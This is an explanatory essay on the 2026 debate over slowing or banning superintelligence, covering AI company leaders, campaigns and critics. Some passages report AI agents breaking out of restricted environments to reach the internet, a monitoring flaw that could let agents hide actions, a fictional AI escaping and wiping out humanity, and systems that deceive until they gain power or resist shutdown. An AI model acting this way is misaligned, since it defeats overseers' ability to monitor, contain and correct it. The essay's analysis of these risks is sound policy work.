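$$T_n = 240\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right) + nw \ \text{ days.}$$

Six generations would take about eight months with no wait, ten and a half months with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and just over two years with a 90-day wait. Even a short wait rules out Chalmers's infinite run of generations in a finite time, and the wait takes up a larger share of each cycle as development speeds up. On these assumptions, Anthropic's own rule would add less than three months, and only the proposed law's 90-day wait would add anything like the extra year that Amodei wants.

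The real gain would probably be smaller in both cases. People and older models could continue research during the wait, and a company might release a series of "updates" so that none counted as a new model.

### How the other leaders answered

Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He told *Fortune* that a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control would be unacceptable, and that companies should not train models unless they can make a solid case that the models will be controllable and aligned (ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026)). Days earlier, Anthropic's Hubinger had given a figure above 10%. If Altman accepted that estimate, the industry's current path would seem unacceptable by his own standard.

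Days later he said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work will be safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also said companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before they act, and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" too.

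On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, writing that they would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future (Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026)). They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crosses each new capability threshold. Altman posted that the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improve (RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026)).

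They suggest measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which they consider the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A score of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss some of the most dangerous gains.

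Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto reports. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping them from the public would not address Amodei's main concern, because recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies, before any release.

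Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, challenged the premise behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's strategies in a post. He called it "lazy" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left. He wrote that people could hardly keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). In a follow-up that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces,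 he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He also said that Zuckerberg had called on all companies to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improvement.

If Wang is right, "someone else will build it anyway" is a weaker excuse than companies have claimed. But he opens the same post by saying that superintelligence is "arriving", and the post contains no commitment by Meta to stay below any level of capability. He wants the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observes that he does not say whether Meta is on it.

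### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not provide them, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense, since a pause by one of several equally advanced companies may achieve little. But it also removes the commitment to pause when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

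Companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

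OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending both training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded, finding unknown software flaws and ways onto the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Altman and Brockman later said that the pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that such decisions were hard to make without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards.

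OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough, though outsiders had some view of them. On 22 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

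Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the most concrete result of the September plan. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The biosecurity group SecureBio, another evaluator, has more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

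These are serious rights, but six people are very few to exercise them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the whole teams of examiners that large banks get, backed by decades of practice. In December Mowshowitz judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given outsiders the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

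At the end of November, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so this was a planned slowdown rather than just a response to an accident.

| Commitment | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company alone | Six METR staff at Anthropic; a pilot review at OpenAI | Nobody, though METR can publish what it finds |
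| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic alone | Announced | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Delay of at least six weeks to pretraining | Anthropic alone | Announced | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Safety case before large reinforcement learning runs | OpenAI alone | In use, according to Altman | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Shared standards and limits on pace | The leading companies, perhaps with government help | Proposed | Depends on the agreement |
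| 60- to 90-day wait and a power to block models | Congress | Proposed | The US government |
| International limits on pace | The US, China and others | Proposed | Depends on the treaty |

The White House Accord, which the leading companies signed in September, is voluntary too. A company could presumably withdraw any promise it made alone, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The measures most likely to gain a year or more all need cooperation from rivals or governments, and none is in force yet.

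### Self-serving delay, or racing under a softer name

Some critics think Amodei mainly wants to hold back his competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on a conservative US site, argues that the inspectors and institutions he favours all have ties to Anthropic, its investors or its founders. It was written just after Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The commentary overstates Anthropic's control over its evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company's terms require evaluators to own no part of it and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners.

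In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he argues that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. Slowing every company equally would tend to keep them in their current order. Reece had made a similar point in June, arguing that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue because that revenue would continue.

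Amodei answers part of this in his November essay. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his proposed law would let the government block even the internal use of a model, including Anthropic's. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The six-week delay is a recent example, though a leader loses less from such a delay than a company struggling to catch up would.

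In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a tougher test of sincerity, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop moving, and no single company would pull ahead. Howard does not want AI to slow down at all, but he argued that people who say they want a slowdown should accept this arrangement. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step toward what he described.

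People who fear superintelligence more than Amodei does have the opposite complaint. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by again calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages its rivals to compete on both. If the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed. He also doubts that required risk reports would change much. Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. This suggests to him that companies will file one document for the law and follow another in practice.

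Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone or oppose even that for the other two reasons.

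On the third reason, Amodei says Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how he would discover that he was wrong. The offer would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance which test results would make it stop, and let someone outside the company judge whether a model had produced them.

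## The case for not building it

Dario Amodei would keep building AI unless he came to believe that nobody could make it safe. Opponents of superintelligence would forbid anyone to build it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, so work would stop while the evidence was unclear. Some opponents are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Others say only that its builders have not shown otherwise, and many would object even if it were safe.

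### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The signers argued that society had already "hit pause on other technologies" that might have been catastrophic.

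The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that somebody shared the letter online before its planned release and that false names got onto the list of signatories. The bigger problem was that the industry ignored the letter. Some signatories later started AI ventures, as Cuthbertson (2026) reports in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, which also describes the industry's response. Musk announced xAI less than four months after he signed. Even if every laboratory had complied, the pause could have ended after six months regardless of what researchers had learned.

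Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that almost anyone worried about AI could sign. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and CAIS wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. This time the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Meta's leadership did (*Statement on AI Extinction*).

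The statement on extinction risk committed its signatories to nothing. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The question was reasonable, because an executive who compares his product to nuclear weapons is also advertising its power. But marketing can't explain why independent academics signed. The statement has also become awkward for the AI companies, since campaigners now cite the executives' warnings as a reason to stop the companies.

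The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, according to Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*. FLI has since listed 134,015 signatures.

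| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When the halt would end | After at least six months | There is no halt | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
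| Altman and Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| What the leading companies did | None paused | Carried on | Carried on at first; OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work in 2026 |

Harrison Dupré noticed in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Musk and Suleyman were also missing from the 2025 list. Altman and Amodei had warned about extinction, and Amodei later signed a request for the option to slow down, but neither signed the 2025 text, which would have stopped their own companies.

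The 2025 statement has had more success with politicians. In September 2026 a British MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar announced theirs the same month. The statement's influence is hard to judge, because both bills followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which probably did more to persuade legislators than the statement did.

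### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, a month before FLI's statement. They claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, a condition the title omits. They leave open the possibility that someone could eventually build it safely.

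Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people. Few AI researchers deny that this is possible in principle, though LeCun and others deny that today's language models lead there.
2. Developers grow modern AI through training rather than design it, and they do not understand why the result behaves as it does. Hardly anyone disputes this.
3. A system that training has made good at hard tasks will pursue goals persistently, because persistence works. Some critics dispute this and think that very capable AI could remain a passive tool.
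4. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended. This is heavily disputed.
5. Pursuing those goals to the full would leave no room for people. This is also disputed.
6. If people resisted, they would lose. Fewer critics contest this, though some doubt that intelligence alone can overcome the slowness of building factories and running experiments.
7. Developers would get no second attempt. This is disputed, mainly by people who expect AI to improve gradually.

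The fourth step rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to survive and reproduce, partly by making sugar taste good. But people later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted either, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI's wants to differ just as much from what it was trained to do.

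For the fifth step, they consider reasons a superintelligence might keep people around, such as their usefulness as workers, trading partners or pets. They reject each one because a system that powerful could almost always make something it preferred out of the same matter and energy.

The book's title needs much more confidence in these steps than its policy does. Suppose that a reader accepts steps 1, 2 and 6, and gives each of the four disputed steps the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole argument is right is then

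$$0.95^4 \approx 81\%, \qquad 0.8^4 \approx 41\%, \qquad 0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

for a reader who gives each step 95%, 80% or 60%. Only the first reader is anywhere near believing the title. But the last reader, who finds every disputed step only slightly more likely than not, still arrives at a higher risk than the 10% that Altman called unacceptable.

Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations. He has argued that splitting a claim into enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely, because people usually underestimate how likely the later stages would be if the earlier ones came true. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as someone using a superintelligence as a weapon.

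### What reviewers objected to

In a short review, the philosopher William MacAskill called the book disappointing and its comparison with evolution weak. Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a system in many situations, look inside it and train it again. He also complained that the book treats any misalignment as catastrophic. A system with slightly wrong goals might prefer a safe bargain with people to a risky attempt to seize power.

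Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution illustrates the problem but is not their whole case. They point to chatbots that encourage users' delusions, even though nobody at the companies wanted that and the chatbots can explain why it is wrong. They think a superintelligence would have no reason to bargain with people it could easily defeat. This argument holds for a system that is sure of winning, but MacAskill's point still applies to the less powerful systems that would come before it.

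In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that the claim about having only one attempt depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book does not properly defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system's failures before they build the next. The authors answer that the speed doesn't matter, because some system will be the first able to kill everyone, and every earlier lesson will have come from systems that could not. They compare AI with space probes, which engineers test for years on Earth but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

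Collier is more convincing about how much people can learn, and the authors are more convincing about when the learning has to be finished. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both sides. Training had clearly produced behaviour that OpenAI did not want, but people noticed, stopped the agents and changed their safeguards. The authors and their critics disagree about whether those changes would also hold for a much stronger system.

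Several reviewers also disliked the middle of the book, which tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes and eventually wipes out humanity. Scott Alexander, a blogger broadly sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares, thought it read too much like science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is an example, not a forecast. They compare it to playing chess against the best program, where a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is fair, but it offers little to anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would be hostile.

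### Asking the builders for proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes the 2025 statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers say it might cause human extinction. Hardin quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this view, the burden of proof is on the companies to show that superintelligence wouldn't be deadly, so the argument doesn't require certainty about extinction.

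Russell told the Associated Press in December 2026 that the companies' plan was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". With one bullet in six chambers, the risk would be about 17%. Bostrom answers that not building superintelligence would also lead to deaths. That is a reason to look for safe ways to get the benefits sooner, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence of safety should be before a launch.

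Sanders makes the same argument with everyday examples. In his Senate speech of 2 December, he said there would be an uproar if a manufacturer sold toys that injured children, and that health departments shut down restaurants that make people sick (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). New medicines are a closer parallel, because their makers have to show that they work and are acceptably safe before selling them, whereas a health department usually acts after it has found a problem.

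Medicines also show why the demand is difficult to meet. A company tests a new drug on a few volunteers at low doses, then on larger groups, so a failure harms only some people. Superintelligence has no equivalent small trial. Researchers can study weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that success with those would carry over. If they are right, scientists might never reach a consensus without a much better theory of how these systems work, in which case the prohibition would be permanent in practice. Its supporters could reasonably answer that people should not build a technology they don't know how to test.

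Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through its own faults or through misuse. That standard is so strict that even cars and kitchen knives would fail it, and regulators would probably have to settle for a very low risk of harm.

The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how many could dissent. Climate science has a panel that governments set up to report on the state of knowledge. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, but it has no power to lift a ban.

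OpenAI moved some way towards Russell's position in November 2026, when Altman and Brockman asked for proof of safeguards at each new capability threshold. But they would expect to keep crossing thresholds, and they did not make public consent a condition.

### Consent, work and power

FLI's proposal would ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The risk of extinction alone cannot justify the second condition, which rests on the belief that nobody has the right to transform everyone else's life without asking. Anthony Aguirre of FLI complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and FLI released a poll with the proposal to show that people would say no.

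The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists human economic obsolescence first, then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally extinction. A trade unionist could therefore sign because of jobs, a retired admiral because of security and a pastor because of dignity, without agreeing about anything else on the list.

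Religious signatories mostly objected to the goal of replacing people. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, wanted AI that relieves suffering and helps people flourish, not machines that people cannot control. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. Moore and several other signatories argued that specialised tools could deliver the cures without the danger. Suleyman, who did not sign, says something similar about medical AI.

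Populists on the left and the right both distrust the AI companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the call for a ban alongside progressives. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that FLI was trying to reach Trump's movement while his White House worked to loosen limits on AI.

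In January 2026 FLI invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, the guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. FLI had invited technology executives to a 2017 conference, but this time it deliberately excluded them.

The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They repeat the demand for a halt to superintelligence, with both conditions, and add many other demands. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists limits on concentrated power, a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist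 shutdown, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The coalition is broad enough to be hard to dismiss as fringe, but its members don't all mean the same thing by superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that the big companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". People already use AI products like that, and a law against systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything would not ban them.

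Public buy-in is as hard to define as scientific consensus. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and FLI does not say whether one country's approval would be enough. One objection is that nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet. The usual reply is that those technologies did not threaten to take control away from people altogether. That is a good reply if one accepts that superintelligence would do so. Someone who expects superintelligence to be an unusually good research tool has much less reason to ask for a global vote.

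### Can a law define superintelligence?

A critic who accepts all of this could still object that a legislature can't forbid something nobody can define. FLI's definitions differ over whether a system must outperform humans at most cognitive tasks or at essentially all of them. A company could try to avoid a ban by making its system slightly worse at a harmless task and claiming that it was no longer superintelligent.

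Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by its danger. His article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that "no human can control". This definition describes what he fears, but it is a poor legal test because every developer would claim that it could control its own system, and a court might find out otherwise only after the system had escaped.

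A ban could instead set its limit well below the point of danger, on something inspectors can measure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The limit is low because nobody knows where the danger starts. But it would also cover a lot of harmless research, and it is unclear whether other countries would accept it.

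Limits on computing power also go out of date. Suppose that a law sets its limit at a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need, and that better methods halve this need every year. The safety margin would disappear in

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ years,}$$

so somebody would have to keep lowering the limit. The Pro-Human declaration's ban on self-copying and on resisting shutdown would not go out of date in this way, but it relies on tests that a clever enough system might recognise.

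There can still be a case for banning superintelligence even though the word is vague. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, without listing every one, and leaves governments to work out what that covers. Pacing also needs definitions, because Amodei's safety thresholds and OpenAI's limits on capability both require somebody to measure how capable a system is. Still, the vagueness means that a one-sentence prohibition is only a statement of aims, and most of its effect would depend on rules its signatories have not yet agreed on.

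### The campaigns of late 2026

Irreplaceable, the most ambitious of the new campaign groups, launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate movement. It asks for "a say" (public control over AI), "a stake" (a share in its economic gains) and "a slowdown" (no systems that put humanity's existence at risk). It organised a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners included Women's March, National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. In early December it began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, a broader demand than FLI's. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

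The group models itself on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze, which the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in The Nation's *Freeze AI!*. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local activists first put the idea on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, where 59% of voters approved it. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The next year, the House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

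Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* makes the victory sound quicker and simpler than it was when it says that after the march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments never adopted a formal freeze. Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the idea in 1984, the party's nominee lost 49 states, and an issue that had attracted both parties became partisan. Lovely still counts the movement as a success, because public pressure pushed Reagan towards arms control and helped make possible the treaties that later cut both arsenals by more than 80%. He wants to stop AI companies from replacing people, so he has a reason to read the history generously, but he draws partly on the work of Henry Maar, a historian of the movement who reached a similar conclusion.

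Forsberg thought her proposal was popular partly because it asked both superpowers to stop together, so supporters did not have to accept falling behind. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a path to binding US regulations by 1 January 2030 but mentions no agreement with China or anyone else. The group also quotes researchers who fear extinction within the decade, and if they are right, regulations in 2030 could come too late.

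A former US nuclear war planner draws the opposite lesson from the same history in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). He argues that the useful treaties limited the most dangerous weapons and gained time without trying to abolish the technology. He would forbid AI from authorising strategic attacks and require licences for models above a set capability, but he would not freeze American development "while China scales". His comparison suits AI that people use as a weapon, but his approach offers less protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory before any army has deployed it.

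The October walkout was much smaller than the 1982 nuclear freeze march in Central Park. Organisers expected events at more than 50 places, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. At the State University of New York at Purchase, dozens of students took part (News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026)). But the group behind the walkout was less than two months old, while the nuclear freeze campaign had more than two years to prepare for its march.

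Critics also question how spontaneous the movement is. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, names no donors on its public pages, and has a strategist who also works for CAIS. Paying organisers is normal in politics and doesn't make the students' worries insincere. But a group that accuses technology executives of making decisions in private ought to disclose who funds it.

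CAIS has also sponsored videos by some supporters of Team Human, a campaign by YouTube creators whose channels have more than 300 million combined subscriptions. The campaign calls for international agreements to slow advanced AI, with monitoring of specialised chips and an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) cautions that the total counts many people more than once and that subscribing to a channel doesn't mean supporting its petition.

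Miotti thinks slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He overstates his case, since extra time would help if researchers used it well, but he is right that slower development towards superintelligence still ends in superintelligence. ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill that would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty to pause frontier AI. Its American branch, PauseAI US, says most of its good effects will probably come from making more moderate safety measures seem possible, so it could succeed even without a pause.

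These groups need far more supporters than the fear of extinction alone has brought them. In February 2026 FLI began an $8 million advertising campaign. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes advertisements from the campaign about children, friendship and manual work. Irreplaceable plans to start from anger over electricity bills, layoffs and data centres. On the day of the walkout, students in Florida talked about surveillance, while Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that demonstrators in Colorado were worried about the climate and programming jobs.

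In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI organiser estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. The organiser admits that the group could turn into a general campaign against AI, and tries to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

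## The case that superintelligence is the wrong subject

Many people who join campaigns against AI care more about jobs, surveillance or electricity bills than about extinction. Some scholars go further and argue, as Newport does, that superintelligence is the wrong thing to debate, though they agree on little else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think much of what companies sell as AI is a con. Yann LeCun expects machines to match people eventually but thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of AI. Sixteen researchers led by Borhane Blili-Hamelin object to AGI as a goal, whatever the technology turns out to do.

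### A slow technology that people can control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI will change the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use the word to mean that AI's effects will be minor.

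Their reasoning starts with how inventions spread. A better model has little economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. This last step takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but there is probably still a gap between trying a tool and depending on it.

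Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that is no help to a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. They see AI as another tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence mostly try to ensure that a powerful system has good goals, but Narayanan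 and Kapoor would keep a capable system from becoming powerful. They would give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk of an AI takeover might be zero and that research could help to find out. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had gained power, but they regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, and think better AI can also help to detect it.

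Several critics of the view that AI is a normal technology accept its economics but reject its conclusion. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that gradual effects at first don't make AI continuous with earlier inventions. Jack Clark of Anthropic makes a similar argument in a lecture published in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (2026). He says people can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as he expects.

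A more damaging objection is that the argument from slow adoption assumes somebody has to decide to adopt the system, whereas an AI that escapes can act without being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an essay built around their work, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They had human attackers in mind, but the same is true of an AI acting against its developer's wishes. Their reassurance about loss of control therefore rests almost entirely on keeping power away from capable systems.

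### A goal that nobody has defined

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the familiar term 'AGI' lets people believe they share a goal when they don't. As a result, they say, researchers pursue AGI and measure progress towards it without first debating what it is for.

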